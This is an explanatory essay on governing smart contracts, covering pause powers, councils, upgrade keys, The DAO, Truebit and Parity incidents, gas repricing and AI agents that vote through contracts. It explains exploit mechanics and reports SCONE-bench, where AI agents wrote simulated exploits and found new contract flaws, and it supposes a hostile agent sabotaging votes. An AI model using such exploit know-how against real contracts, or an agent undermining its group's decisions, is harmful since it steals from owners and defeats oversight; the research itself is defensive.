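Two kinds of time limit reduce the danger. A contract can end each pause automatically, for example after 72 hours, so that someone with a stolen key can't freeze it forever. It can also end the power to pause on a fixed date, after which no one can stop the contract. According to Elem and Talmon, the exchange Balancer allowed some of its token pools to be paused only during a fixed period, so that they would eventually become immutable, and in November 2025 an attack succeeded in pools whose period had ended. They recommend that the power to pause lapse only after the code has passed specific tests, such as formal verification or a long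 period in which outsiders paid to look for bugs find no critical ones. A contract can't observe whether its code has passed such tests, so someone would have to certify it, and that person could keep the power alive indefinitely by withholding approval.

Software can also trigger a freeze. Ruan and Zhang describe a guardian module that freezes an agent when its reasoning strays from its mandate by more than two standard deviations, and that caps each agent at 40 tool calls per task. Human adjudicators can adjust both numbers. This flexibility is sensible because a threshold that is too strict will keep freezing honest agents, and nobody can know the right setting until the agents have worked for a while.

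### Councils

Any of these powers can belong to a council, a group of people who share a multisignature wallet. Once enough members have signed an action, someone submits the signatures in one transaction, and the wallet checks them before carrying out the action. The check has to be thorough. *Lessons Not Learned* (2026), a study of the bridges that carry assets between blockchains, examines whether the code verifies every signature, matches it to an authorised signer and counts only distinct signers. Without the last test, one member could sign three times and be counted as three people.

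A thief has to steal four keys to act through a four-of-five council, but only two to block it. Some wallets also let contracts bypass the signatures. Owners of Safe, a widely used multisignature wallet, can install modules, separate contracts that can act for the wallet without collecting signatures each time. Algithami suggests using a module to give an agent a small, limited allowance while people keep control of everything else. But if the module's limits contain a mistake, the agent or an intruder can spend beyond the allowance, however many signatures the wallet normally requires.

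Councils are slower than small groups of key holders but much faster than community votes. Elem and Talmon examined 52 interventions with verified timing, nearly all of them responses to thefts and technical failures. Small groups of key holders contained the problem in a median of about 30 minutes, councils took 60 to 90 minutes, and community votes took days or weeks.

They weigh this speed against the cost of trusting someone with the power at all. In their model, the expected cost of an emergency arrangement *m* is

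ExpectedCost(*m*) = CentralizationCost(*m*) + Σ Pr[*h*] × (Time(*m*) × DamageRate(*h*) + BlastRate(*m*))

The sum is over the possible types of incident *h*. CentralizationCost is the ongoing burden of having the power, even if nobody ever uses it, and BlastRate is the one-off disruption from using it.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a fault that leaks $1,000 an hour, and a stop causes $5,000 of disruption. Leaving out the standing cost, the formula gives an expected cost of $550 for a single key holder who acts in half an hour, $650 for a council that takes an hour and a half, and $7,700 for a vote that takes three days. The single key holder is therefore a better choice than the council only if trusting that person costs less than $100 more than trusting the council. If the leak were $1 million an hour, that gap would be $100,000. Elem and Talmon caution that designers can't measure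 the standing cost with much confidence, and offer the formula as a structured way to think.

### Limits without a blockchain

The first school can point to a working alternative that needs no blockchain. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) begins with a team whose two agents kept asking each other for clarification in a loop that ran unnoticed for eleven days and cost $47,000. The paper's remedy is a specification of the agent's inputs, outputs, permitted skills, resource budget, time limit, success criteria and the conditions that end the job. Whoever is in charge can also cancel the job at any time.

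A monitor outside the agent enforces these limits. Ye and Tan distinguish soft enforcement, which tells the agent how much budget remains and relies on it to economise, from hard enforcement, which checks consumption after each action and halts the agent if it is over budget. When an agent delegates work, its subordinates' combined budgets must not exceed its own. The monitor can't interrupt a single expensive call to a language model, because the number of tokens, the units of text providers charge for, is known only when the call ends.

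In their largest test, pairs of agents attempted 70 programming problems twice, once with a budget of 50,000 tokens and a cap of three attempts, and once with no token budget and six attempts. With the tighter limits they used 90 per cent fewer tokens, an average of 3,461 instead of 34,606. They also solved slightly fewer problems, 52.9 per cent against 60 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both averages were far below the budget, so most of the saving probably came from the lower cap on attempts and from reminders in the agents' instructions. In a second test, teams of three agents stayed within their shared budget in all 50 trials. One agent used 56,000 tokens against its own limit of 40,000 before the monitor halted it, which shows that the halt works but can come late.

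For a company with its own agents, this does much of what a smart contract would do, and the company can fix a bad limit in a minute. But nobody in these tests attacked the monitor or tried to change the limits. Ye and Tan's system protects an owner from runaway agents, but it doesn't protect one firm from another firm that runs the monitor.

### The master key objection

An upgrade key gives its holder power over the voting rule, the spending limit, the escalation rule and even the pause function, because new code can leave any of them out. Defenders of immutability make the serious objection that the other rules therefore hold only as long as the key holder allows, and that a thief like the one who attacked Stake DAO needs only one key.

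The second school replies that nobody should hold such a key alone or be able to use it at once, and that the fastest powers should be the weakest. Applied to the shared budget of firms X and Y, with the money in a permanent contract and the voting rule in a replaceable one, its advice might look like this:

```
pay(amount, recipient):  only the current voting rule; only if not stopped
    send the money, up to 5,000 dollars a day in total
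schedule(new rule):      only the council, 4 of 5 signatures
    save new rule as pending; ready = now + 7 days
cancel():                only firm X or firm Y
    delete the pending rule
apply():                 anyone; only if a rule is pending and now >= ready
    current voting rule = pending rule
stop():                  only the guardians, 2 of 3 signatures
    block payments for 10 days; then no new stop for 30 days
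```

The firms could now repair the faults in the original voting rule, for instance by adding a way to vote no. A thief with four council keys could schedule a hostile rule, but either firm would have a week to cancel it. As long as the firms stayed alert, the thief could at most keep replacing honest repairs with hostile rules, which would leave the firms about as well off as they would have been with an immutable contract. If they missed a hostile rule, the thief could take at most $5,000 a day until the guardians acted. A thief with two guardian keys could block payments for ten days in every forty but could not take any money.

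The delay and the divided keys reduce *p*, the chance that someone rewrites the rule. If there is a 2 per cent chance that someone steals four council keys in a year, and a 10 per cent chance that both firms then miss the announcement, the chance of a hostile rewrite that year is 0.2 per cent. This assumes that the two events are unrelated, but an intruder who can steal keys from X's systems may also be able to switch off the alerts. If both firms buy their security software from the same vendor, a single failure there could also leave both unprotected.

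The stop also has to last longer than the delay. If the guardians could block payments for only three days, the agents would resume work four days before any repair could take effect, while the contract still had a fault that the pending repair had made public. However, a longer stop makes a stolen stop key more disruptive.

An emergency stop that blocks payments but allows upgrades suits a fault in the rules, because people can still install the repair. When keys are stolen or broken, upgrades need to stop too. *Lessons Not Learned* asks whether a bridge has a "bunker mode", an emergency stop that also halts upgrades and changes of authority, and that no broken key can lift. In the design above, the firms would instead have to cancel each hostile change as it appears.

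Emergency powers also tend to outlive the emergency. Elem and Talmon note that Israel has repeatedly renewed a state of emergency since 1948, and suggest that councils should need regular reauthorisation. In the example, the guardians' power could lapse each year unless both firms renew it. But a firm that forgot to renew it, or refused in order to gain leverage in another dispute, could leave the budget without an emergency stop.

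Finally, the second school still relies on immutability, because the five functions above cannot be changed. If an error made `cancel` fail, no one could repair it, and a thief with the council's keys could install any voting rule after a week. Designers have to get these five functions right before deploying them, just as they would have to get every rule right in a fully fixed system.

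## Can errors be found before the rules are fixed? The DAO and later exploits

Advocates of fixed rules and advocates of correctable ones disagree first about how likely programmers are to get their code right before they deploy it. If careful programmers nearly always catch their errors before deployment, little is lost by making the rules impossible to repair. The DAO, a fund that lost about $50 million in June 2016, is a good test because critics could read its code for weeks beforehand, and a programmer publicly described the flaw eight days before the theft.

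### A fund without managers

The DAO opened on 30 April 2016, running code written by Slock.it, a German start-up. According to Gerard, 11,000 people put in more than $150 million in ether, the largest crowdfunding up to that time. Contributors received tokens, and token holders voted on which projects the fund should pay for. Estimates of its share of all ether in late May range from 14 to 16 per cent.

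In a fund like this, a large enough bloc of token holders could vote to pay everything to itself. The designers gave the minority two defences. Curators, who included well-known Ethereum developers, had to approve an address before the fund could pay it. Any holder could also "split", moving their share of the ether into a new fund, called a child DAO, with the same code and a new curator. This let people who expected to lose a vote leave with their money. The attacker exploited an error in the split function, which was meant to protect minority voters.

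The fund's terms gave the code precedence over any description of it, and a disclaimer on the DAO Wiki said that tokens could be used only under the terms of that code. Rodrigues (2018), in *Law and the Blockchain*, points out that by making the code the entire agreement, The DAO's organisers left courts no room to fill its gaps.

### A voting rule that discouraged voting no

On 27 May, Dino Mark, Vlad Zamfir (a curator) and Emin Gün Sirer asked the curators to stop approving proposals until the rules were improved. Their appeal, Hacking Distributed's *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on The DAO* (2016), lists seven concerns, all of which would have remained even if the code had contained no bugs.

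The main flaw was that holders who voted on a proposal could not split from The DAO until the vote ended. Suppose an investor has a stake of 100 ether and expects a bad proposal to waste 10 of it. An investor who splits off at once keeps 100, while one who votes no keeps 100 if the proposal fails but only 90 if it passes. If *s* is the chance that it passes, voting no is worth 100 − 10*s* ether on average, which is never better than leaving. Supporters had no such reason to hold back, so yes votes would arrive early while opponents waited or left.

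A large investor could exploit this reluctance by voting yes at the last moment on a proposal that paid that investor. Some proposals needed a quorum of only 20 per cent, so just over 10 per cent voting yes could be enough. One holder already had 7.7 per cent of the votes and needed allies with only another 2.3 per cent.

The three critics suggested a grace period after each vote, in which the losers could withdraw before the money went out, and instant withdrawals to an ordinary account. They did not want to rely on token holders to vote down every proposal in the meantime, because that would have used the same faulty voting rule. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ethereum's $150-Million DAO Opens for Business*, investors had to trust both that the software was secure and that the governance model worked as intended. The critics said The DAO's creators had got the governance model wrong, and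 three weeks later the attacker showed that the software was not secure either.

### Eight days' warning

Programmers had known about this kind of coding error for nearly two years. In Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026), one of the people who called for the moratorium recalls that a colleague, Andrew Miller, warned in August 2014 about "reentrant" contracts, which an outsider can call again before the first call has finished.

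In June 2016 a user of the code-sharing site GitHub pointed out how badly this could affect contracts that hold money. Peter Vessenes, of the Blockchain Foundation, took up the point on his blog on 9 June, writing that "your smart contract is probably vulnerable to being emptied" if it kept track of users' balances and its programmers had not been extremely careful. According to CoinDesk's *Leaderless DAO Put to the Test Following Ethereum Vulnerability* (2016), the team behind another project, Maker, tested the attack and found that it worked. Someone called eththrowa read about the test, found the same pattern in The DAO's code and reported it on the members' forum. Slock.it's founder, Stephen Tual, linked to a fix a day later.

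On 12 June Tual announced that no DAO funds were at risk. The function that eththrowa had identified paid out rewards from successful projects, and The DAO had not funded any projects yet, so there were no rewards to steal. By then the attacker was probably already waiting. The draining began on 17 June, and a split proposal had to stay open for a week before anyone could carry it out, so the attacker must have filed the one used in the theft, number 59, "Lonely, so Lonely", by 10 June.

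### How the attacker withdrew the same share many times

Simplified, the split function worked like this:

```
split():                              // called by a token holder
    share = tokens[caller] × saved pool / saved total of tokens
    send share to the caller's child DAO
    pay the caller any rewards due    // can run the caller's own code
    tokens[caller] = 0
```

The caller can be a contract, which can run its own code when it receives a payment. The attacker's contract called `split` again when it received the reward payment. The first call had not reached its last line, so the ledger still recorded the attacker's full balance, and the second call paid out the same share.

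If the pool holds 100 ether and the attacker has 10 of the 100 tokens, one normal split should move 10 ether and leave 90.

| Call | Attacker's tokens on record | Ether moved | Ether left in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 2, made during call 1 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| 3, made during call 2 | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| ... | 10 | 10 | ... |
| 10, made during call 9 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The share stays at 10 even as the pool shrinks, because the formula uses figures that the contract saved before the theft began. After the tenth payment the attacker's contract stops calling. All ten calls then run their last line, which sets the balance to zero, but the ether has already been sent. If the contract had set the balance to zero before it sent anything, the second call would have moved no ether.

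In the real attack, Ethereum's limit on nested calls allowed only about thirty payments per round, so the attacker needed a way to reuse the same tokens. Before the contract set the account's balance to zero, the attacker moved the tokens to a second account, and the contract then zeroed an empty account. The attacker moved the tokens back and started another round.

Tual's assurance was wrong because a reward payment of zero still ran the attacker's code, which then took money from the main pool. Slock.it's fix left the contract open to the same attack. It reordered the steps inside the reward function so that nobody could collect a reward twice, but the function would still send a payment of zero in the middle of a split. A reviewer who read the functions one at a time could easily have approved the new reward function, because the danger came from calling it before the split had updated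 the balance.

Even a correct fix would have come too late. According to Gerard, changing the code required two weeks of agreement among the participants, so a vote that began on the day of Vessenes's post would have ended on 23 June, six days after the attack. Investors could not withdraw their money directly either. Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016), published by Sirer on the day of the attack, explains that their only exit was the split. Splitting locked their ether for 27 days in a child DAO with the same flaw, and turning it back into ordinary ether took another 34 days.

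The same 27-day delay applied to the attacker, which gave Ethereum's community time to undo the theft with the July hard fork. In *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*, posted on the day of the attack, Ethereum co-founder Buterin (2016) advised contract authors not to put more than about $10 million into most contracts until people had more experience and better tools.

### Better tools and old code

Programmers are now routinely advised to follow the order of steps that would have protected The DAO, and newer versions of Solidity, the language of most Ethereum contracts, catch some errors automatically. However, a contract already on the chain does not benefit from a better compiler unless someone can replace its code.

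On 8 January 2026 an attacker took 8,535 ether, about $26.6 million, from Truebit, a service for verifying computations. The Block's *Truebit's native token TRU plunges 99.9% after $26 million exploit* (2026) reports that the vulnerable contract was five years old. The contract calculated a price for each order of Truebit's token it sold, and the calculation could overflow.

An overflow occurs when a result is too big for the space that holds it. If a contract could store only three digits, a price of 1,004 would be stored as 004, and a buyer would pay 4. Real contracts can usually store numbers of up to 78 digits, so the attacker had to place an extremely large order to exceed the limit. According to CertiK's *Truebit Incident Analysis*, the attacker created tokens for no ether and sold them in the same transaction, and a second attacker then took about $224,000. Solidity has checked for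 overflows automatically since version 0.8.0, but Truebit's contract used an older version.

Before the theft, an observer could have cited those five years as evidence that the contract was safe. Elem and Talmon propose letting a pause power lapse once a contract has gone a long time without anyone finding a critical bug, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many skilled people were looking. Halborn's *Explained* notes that Truebit's source code was not public. This probably deterred honest reviewers more than thieves, since a thief could gain $26 million by working out the code.

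### What audits and proofs can establish

In an audit, experts read the code and look for mistakes. Hinkes writes that this is difficult because a human reviewer has to interpret the code and infer what the computer will do when it runs. Slock.it had the designer of Solidity review its code, and he missed the flaw too. Hacking Distributed concluded that if he could not make something like The DAO secure, nobody could.

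Formal verification proves that a property holds for every possible input and every order of calls, so nobody has to infer it from reading the code. A suitable property for The DAO would have been that the pool always contains at least as much ether as the ledger records as owed to token holders, including whenever outside code can run. In the example with 100 tokens, the attacker's code first runs when the pool is down to 90 but the ledger still shows 100 owed, so the proof fails there and the programmer can see where to look. With the steps in the right order, both figures are 90. Checking that a larger order never costs less than a smaller one would similarly have exposed the overflow in Truebit's contract.

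Both properties are easy to state after the theft, but someone has to write them into a specification beforehand. The DAO had no specification, and its code had hardly any comments. Because there was no specification, Sirer was not sure that the attack counted as a hack. He wrote that the hacker had "read the fine print better than most", and that if the attacker had lost money by mistake, the developers would have kept it and told him that this was how programmable money worked. The DAO's terms ranked the code above every description of it, which left no standard by which anyone could call the code wrong.

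Proving that code meets its specification does not show that the specified rules are good. If The DAO's programmers had specified that nobody who has voted may split until the vote ends, a verifier could have proved that their code enforced this rule, but opponents of a proposal would still have had good reason not to vote.

The same can happen to the seven agents. Suppose their designers add the missing no vote and, because some agents are slow to respond, let a decision stand once three have voted:

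```
vote(action, choice):  only agents; only while open; one vote each
    record choice
    if votes >= 3 and yes > no: execute action; mark it closed
```

The specification has three clauses: only votes from the seven registered keys count, no key is counted twice, and an action goes ahead only with at least three votes and more yes votes than no votes. The code satisfies all three, and a verifier could prove it.

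A new version of the product comes up for release with a serious fault. Agents A1 to A3 read the release notes and approve it within ten minutes. The other four run the full set of tests, which takes three hours, find the fault and decide to vote against the release. The group now opposes it by four to three, but the contract approved it three to nil almost three hours earlier. The designers wanted the whole group's judgment, but the rule counted only the votes of the three fastest members, who were fastest because they had checked least.

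They could make the contract wait a full day, but that would also delay urgent security fixes. They could require all seven votes, but then one broken agent could block everything. A verifier can prove that the code implements either choice, but people have to decide which they want. They could also test the rule on past releases with known faults, which would probably expose the problem here. But such tests cover only situations that have already come up, and a fixed rule also has to work in new ones.

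### AI agents that look for exploits

AI may change how many errors people find before deployment. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project for the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research training programmes, built SCONE-bench, a test based on 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. An AI agent gets a contract's source code, a private copy of the blockchain as it stood at a chosen moment, and 60 minutes to write an exploit that leaves it with more money than it started with. All the thefts were simulated.

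Ten models together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts, with up to eight attempts at each. Because the models' training data might have described some of these attacks, a separate analysis covered contracts that attackers had exploited after that data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these, about 56 per cent, for up to $4.6 million. A year earlier, models had exploited 2 per cent, for $5,000.

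The money totals depend on a few contracts. Two of the 19 account for 92 per cent of the value, and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million of its $3.7 million from a single contract. The estimate that takings doubled every 1.3 months is therefore less reliable than the rise in the share of contracts exploited. Xiao and colleagues write that agents could have carried out more than half of the blockchain exploits of 2025. That claim is too broad, because they left out thefts that relied on stolen keys or on deceiving people.

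The more telling experiment used contracts with no known flaws. The researchers started with 9.4 million contracts that had appeared on one blockchain over six months, kept the 2,849 that had public source code, recent trading and at least $1,000 available to trade, and had Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 scan each one once. Both agents found the same two new flaws:

- A function that was supposed to estimate a user's rewards also credited them. The programmer had left out the word that makes a function read-only, so anyone could call it repeatedly and collect tokens.
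- A service for launching new tokens let anyone collect the fees on a token whose creator had not named a recipient.

GPT-5's scan cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. The exploits were worth $3,694, so an attacker would have made a profit of about $109 on each. The models date from 2025, so these figures probably understate what attackers can do now.

These costs favor contract authors, who each have only one contract to check, while an attacker has to pay for thousands of scans of sound contracts to find one worth robbing. At $1.22 a run, a hundred attempts to break a new voting rule would cost $122. The missing word in the rewards function is also the kind of slip that a tired human reviewer overlooks. Xiao and colleagues designed their tool to let developers attack their own contracts before deployment, and published the benchmark because, they argue, attackers have enough reason to build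 such tools anyway.

For contracts that no one can patch, the same progress raises the risk every year. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 new contracts have a serious flaw and agents find 65 per cent of them, the rate at which Opus 4.5 exploited the 20 newest contracts in its test. Developers repair 65 contracts and deploy 35 with an unnoticed flaw. The number missed would probably be higher, since human attackers had already found every flaw in the benchmark, which suggests that those were not the hardest to find. Next year's models will find some of the 35. Owners of upgradeable contracts can run the new models too and try to repair the code first. Developers of immutable contracts can use only the models available at deployment to find flaws in time to fix them, while attackers can use every model released afterwards.

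The two new flaws suggest how such a race might go. The developers of the rewards contract did not answer the researchers' messages, and a well-meaning hacker eventually withdrew the money and returned it to its owners. The researchers found no way to contact the developer of the token-launching service, and four days after their agent found the flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. That is shorter than the seven-day delay in the design for firms X and Y, so only the guardians' stop could have protected the budget in time. An immutable contract with no stop function would have remained open to attack until all its money was gone.

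Defenders of fixed rules can reply that constant scanning makes a contract's survival stronger evidence that its code is sound. Truebit's five years without an exploit proved little, because few people may have looked for flaws. A contract with public code and a large balance that has withstood a year of cheap automated attacks has been tested more thoroughly, though only against the models that have existed so far.

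The research also doesn't show that short rules are safe. Xiao and colleagues found no meaningful link between the complexity of a contract's code and the amount an agent could steal from it, which depended mainly on how much the contract held. But every contract they compared had a flaw, so the result doesn't show how often simple contracts fail. It does support Buterin's advice to limit how much money a contract holds. If seven agents use a voting rule that controls only a $50,000 budget, a flaw in the rule can lose them at most $50,000.

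SCONE-bench counts an exploit as successful only if the agent ends up with more of the blockchain's currency. The faulty release that passed by three votes to none would not count as an exploit, because nobody stole anything and the contract did what its code specified. An AI reviewer could look for this kind of error only if the designers told it what they wanted the vote to measure.

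## What happens when fixed rules lose something they depend on? The Parity wallet freeze

Code can pass every test before deployment and still stop working years later because it depends on things its developers do not control. These include the blockchain that runs it, sometimes code in other contracts, and, for a voting rule, voters. In November 2017, a stranger deleted code shared by 587 wallets, and the owners could no longer use their money.

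### One library for every wallet

Parity Technologies, a company that writes Ethereum software, offered a multisignature wallet that was popular with companies. Publishing code on Ethereum costs ether, so programmers try to publish as little as possible. Parity saved money by putting the wallets' shared code in a single contract, called a library, as Qureshi explains in a freeCodeCamp article about the first theft from these wallets. Each customer's wallet was a short contract that held the ether and the list of owners and used the library's code for everything else. Upgradeable contracts also run code stored at another address, but in a Parity wallet no one could change that address.

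In July 2017 a thief took about $31 million from Parity wallets by calling `initWallet`, the function that names the owners of a new wallet, on wallets that already had owners. Parity deployed a corrected library the next day, 20 July. In simplified form, the new arrangement looked like this:

```
WALLET (one per customer)
    owners, number of owners, ether
    library = fixed address
    any call: run the library's code on this wallet's data

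LIBRARY (one for all customers)
    initWallet(names):  only if number of owners = 0
        owners = names
    pay(...):           only with enough owners' signatures
    kill():             only with enough owners' signatures
        delete this contract's code
```

The new condition on `initWallet` stopped the July attack. When a wallet borrowed the function, the condition checked the wallet's own data, where the number of owners was already above zero. But the library was also a contract with its own data, and Parity had never named any owners there. HackerNoon's *Postmortem* points out that for about 110 days, anyone could become the library's owner by calling `initWallet` on it directly.

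The library had a `kill` function because Parity had adapted the library's code from an older wallet. According to Coin Bureau, the function was meant to let owners retire a wallet they no longer needed. This made sense for a single customer's wallet, but in a shared library it let one owner disable every wallet that relied on it.

### The warning and the accident

A programmer called 3esmit noticed in August that the library had no owner and wrote to Parity on GitHub. IBTimes UK's *Ethereum wallet firm was warned about critical bug* quotes the advice to call `initWallet` on the library "just to ensure no one will use it". This would have required one transaction, but Parity took it as a suggestion for a "convenience enhancement" and, as Sophos reports, planned to include the change in a later regular update.

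On 6 November a user called devops199 took ownership of the contract before anyone else had and deleted it. According to the timeline in *Parity Multisig Wallet Bug Locks 513k ETH* (2017), devops199 called `initWallet` at 14:33 UTC and `kill` at 15:25. At 15:54 devops199 opened an issue on Parity's GitHub page titled "anyone can kill your contract", which explained that taking ownership had been possible because the contract was uninitialised. Parity published a warning on Twitter at 19:51, more than four hours after the deletion.

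Devops199 said it was an accident, and gained none of the ether. Vice called the decision to run `kill` "a point of some consternation". The motive matters little to contract designers, because an attacker could have made the same two calls.

In its post-mortem of 15 November, Parity counted 587 wallets holding 513,774.16 ether, then worth about $162 million, according to IBTimes UK. One wallet held more than half of that value, about $90 million raised by the blockchain project Polkadot.

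### Why the money could not move

After the deletion, the ledger still recorded each wallet's full balance, and the owners still had their keys. They could sign a valid payment request and send it to the wallet, which would forward it to the library's address, but that address no longer held any code. Packet Storm's *Ethereum Wallets Worth 280M Accidentally Frozen By Flaw* quotes Parity's explanation that every function able to change a wallet's data had been in the library. Only code can move a contract's ether, so neither the owners nor a thief could withdraw it.

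The wallets did not reliably report an error. One user wrote on the GitHub page that the ownership check returned "true" for any address.

A multisignature wallet is supposed to survive the loss of a key, but these wallets had no backup for the library they depended on. No one could alter the wallets' code, either. If customers had been able to change the library address, Parity could have published a new copy that evening and each customer could have switched to it. The function for switching would have had to be in the wallet itself, because a function in the library would have disappeared with the rest of the library's code.

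According to Finance Magnates' *Parity*, Parity acknowledged that the freeze would not have happened if the library had contained no `kill` function. 3esmit's advice that Parity name itself the library's owner would also have prevented the freeze, but Parity, or anyone who stole its key, could still have deleted the code behind every wallet.

Parity then proposed several changes to Ethereum that would have let a deleted contract's creator put new code at the same address. Hacking Distributed examined these proposals that December. Ethereum's community adopted none of them. Since March 2024, an Ethereum contract can delete its code only in the transaction that created it, so this exact accident could not happen again. However, a fixed contract can still depend on an upgradeable one, and whoever holds the upgrade key can break the fixed contract just as thoroughly.

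### When the platform changes its prices

The March 2024 change made old contracts safer, but other changes to the chain's rules have broken them, usually because of gas. Gas is Ethereum's unit for measuring computation. The rules set how much gas each instruction uses, and each transaction has a gas limit. If a transaction reaches its limit before it finishes, it fails and the chain undoes its effects. Developers occasionally change the amounts, because some instructions become slower as the chain's stored data grows. If an instruction uses too little gas for the work it requires, attackers can clog the network with it.

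In December 2019 an upgrade called Istanbul raised the gas needed to read one stored value from 200 to 800. This caused problems for organisations built with Aragon, a toolkit for creating DAOs. Solidity's two simplest commands for sending ether allow the recipient only 2,300 gas. Aragon (2019) explains that this limit was meant to prevent attacks like the one on The DAO, since a recipient with so little gas cannot call back and withdraw again. Aragon's older contracts were designed to accept a deposit within 2,300 gas. After the upgrade they needed 2,359, so deposits sent with those commands would fail.

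In CoinDesk's *Ethereum's Istanbul Upgrade Will Break 680 Smart Contracts on Aragon*, "break" overstates what happened to most of the organisations. According to Aragon, they would lose only the ability to receive ether from other contracts. People could still deposit from ordinary accounts and withdraw as before, and the company expected the vast majority of organisations to notice nothing. Organisations that needed deposits from other contracts had to set up a new organisation and move everything to it, because the affected contracts were not upgradeable.

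Both accounts were written before the upgrade. Afterwards, Quantstamp's *Breaking Bad Contracts* confirmed that the new prices had "a significant impact on a number of smart contracts". Before the upgrade, the contract-auditing firm ChainSecurity had calculated that the gas needed by a function used by the exchange KyberSwap would rise from 1,943 to 2,543, also over the limit.

Some developers objected on principle. A participant in the forum thread *EIP 1884*, named after the proposal for the new prices, wrote that changing the platform's rules "breaks the immutability of smart contracts" and should be a last resort. Defenders could answer that underpriced instructions endanger every contract on the network, including the immutable ones. Both arguments are right, and the people who maintain Ethereum had to choose between them. The owners of fixed contracts could object, but they could not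 adapt their code if the upgrade went ahead.

The same problem returned on a larger scale in 2026. An upgrade called Glamsterdam raises the price of storing new data so that the network can handle more transactions without overloading the computers that run it. In *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026), the Ethereum Foundation reports that its researchers replayed past transactions under the new prices. The large majority ended exactly as before. Some ran out of gas but succeeded with a higher limit, which the user can set. A small group failed at any limit, typically because programmers had written fixed gas amounts into the code, including the same 2,300.

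Developers planned to activate the upgrade on 26 October on Hoodi, an Ethereum test network. On 13 October ChainSecurity published an analysis of how the new prices could affect existing contracts, and nine days later the developers cancelled the test. BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum zieht die Notbremse* describes two dangers. Storing a new item could, in some conditions, cost 110,020 gas instead of 22,100, so a contract with a fixed gas allowance would fail at a valid task. The second danger affects some contracts that catch a failed step and carry on. Their programmers rely on the transaction then running out of gas, which makes the chain undo all of it. Under the new rules, there could be enough gas left to finish the transaction and record the failure permanently.

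Suppose the seven-agent contract did this with payments, and caught any failed payment and then marked the proposal closed. A faulty or hostile agent could cast the fifth vote with a gas limit high enough to record the vote but too low to complete the payment. Under the old prices, the transaction would run out of gas and the chain would undo it, so someone could vote again. Under the new prices, the contract might close the proposal without paying. An agent with one vote could then cancel decisions that the others had approved, although nobody had changed the voting rule.

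When the developers cancelled the test, ChainSecurity had shown that the mechanism existed but had not identified a protocol that someone could rob. By 6 November the firm had found a few projects that would be vulnerable, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Research & Development* (2026). Marius van der Wijden, a developer at the foundation, estimated that the change could affect around 15,000 contracts (CryptoPotato, *Ethereum’s Much-Awaited Glamsterdam Upgrade Finally Gets a December Test Date*).

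On 26 November the developers decided to keep the new storage prices unchanged. The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026) reports the new test date and says they have not set a date for Ethereum itself. The delay gives affected projects time to adapt. Coin Insider's *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Faces 2027 Delay Over Smart Contract Compatibility* says foundation staff contacted more than 50 companies, and some will have to change their code or move to new contracts. If nobody can change a contract's code, moving is the only option, and if its developers have disappeared, there will be nobody to organise the move.

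The testers found these problems before any money was at risk. But replaying past transactions tests only the functions people have used. An escalation rule or an emergency stop might run once in five years, so it could fail under the new prices without any replay showing it. The owners of such a contract would need to try its rarely used functions on a test network before each upgrade.

Voters' keys also depend on the platform. The Ethereum Foundation is preparing to replace the chain's cryptography because it expects quantum computers to weaken the mathematics behind it, and perhaps AI to do so sooner. A contract with a permanent list of seven voters would keep working after that change only if the agents could keep their old addresses under the new system.

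### Agents that stop voting

A group of AI agents can lose a voter in more ways than a group of people can. The company that provides an agent's language model may retire the model. Someone may delete the only copy of the agent's signing key, or the firm that runs the agent may go out of business.

A group can keep a retired model's vote if the agent's operator holds the key. The operator can connect a new model to the key, and the contract will accept the new model's votes because it checks only the signature. The group then has a voter whose judgment nobody has tested. Designs that accept only an approved version of the agent, running in sealed hardware, prevent this swap, so the group loses the vote when the model is retired.

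Under the five-vote rule, agents A1 to A7 can no longer approve anything once three of them are gone. Suppose each agent has a 10 per cent chance per year of being lost for good, that the losses are independent, and that nobody can replace a lost agent. If *q* is the chance that a particular agent has gone by a given date, the chance that at least three have gone is

P = Σ C(7, *k*) *q*^*k* (1 − *q*)^(7 − *k*), for *k* from 3 to 7

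where C(7, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* agents out of seven. It is quicker to work out the chance that none, one or two have gone and subtract it from 1:

P = 1 − [(1 − *q*)^7 + 7*q*(1 − *q*)^6 + 21*q*²(1 − *q*)^5]

After one year *q* is 0.1, so P = 1 − (0.478 + 0.372 + 0.124), or 2.6 per cent. After three years each agent has a 0.9³ = 0.729 chance of still being there, so *q* is 0.271 and P is 28.8 per cent. After five years P is 60 per cent. The risk rises much more than proportionally with time because the first two losses do no visible harm. If a group has run smoothly for two years but has only five agents left, one more failure will leave it unable to pass a vote.

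The 10 per cent figure is only an illustration. The assumption that agents fail independently matters more, because they often run on the same model. Suppose instead that a provider has the same 10 per cent chance of failing each year, and that every agent using it is lost when it fails.

| Providers used by the seven agents | Vote blocked after 1 year | Vote blocked after 3 years | All seven gone after 3 years |
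|---|---|---|---|
| Seven, one agent each | 2.6% | 28.8% | 0.01% |
| Four (2, 2, 2 and 1 agents) | 5.2% | 29.8% | 0.5% |
| Two (4 and 3 agents) | 19.0% | 46.9% | 7.3% |
| One | 10.0% | 27.1% | 27.1% |

With a single provider, the chance of a blocked vote after three years is about the same as with seven, but all the agents are lost at once, so the owners get no warning from earlier losses. Two providers give the highest chance of a blocked vote, because losing either one removes at least three agents. Firms X and Y would probably end up with this arrangement if X ran its four agents on one company's model and Y ran its three on another's.

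### An escalation address that no one watches

The escalation rule was meant to cover this, since H can still approve payments after the agents have lost their vote. But one person then controls the seven-agent system's wallet, and the surviving agents can only make suggestions.

H is a fixed address too. The person who holds its key may lose it or change jobs, and the alerts may go to an inbox that nobody reads. The contract receives no response whether H is absent or still deciding, so a proposal would stay open indefinitely. The firms would not notice until the agents first deadlocked, which is when they would need H. If H also has a 10 per cent chance per year of being lost, independently of the agents, the chance that both the vote and the escalation have failed after three years is 7.8 per cent.

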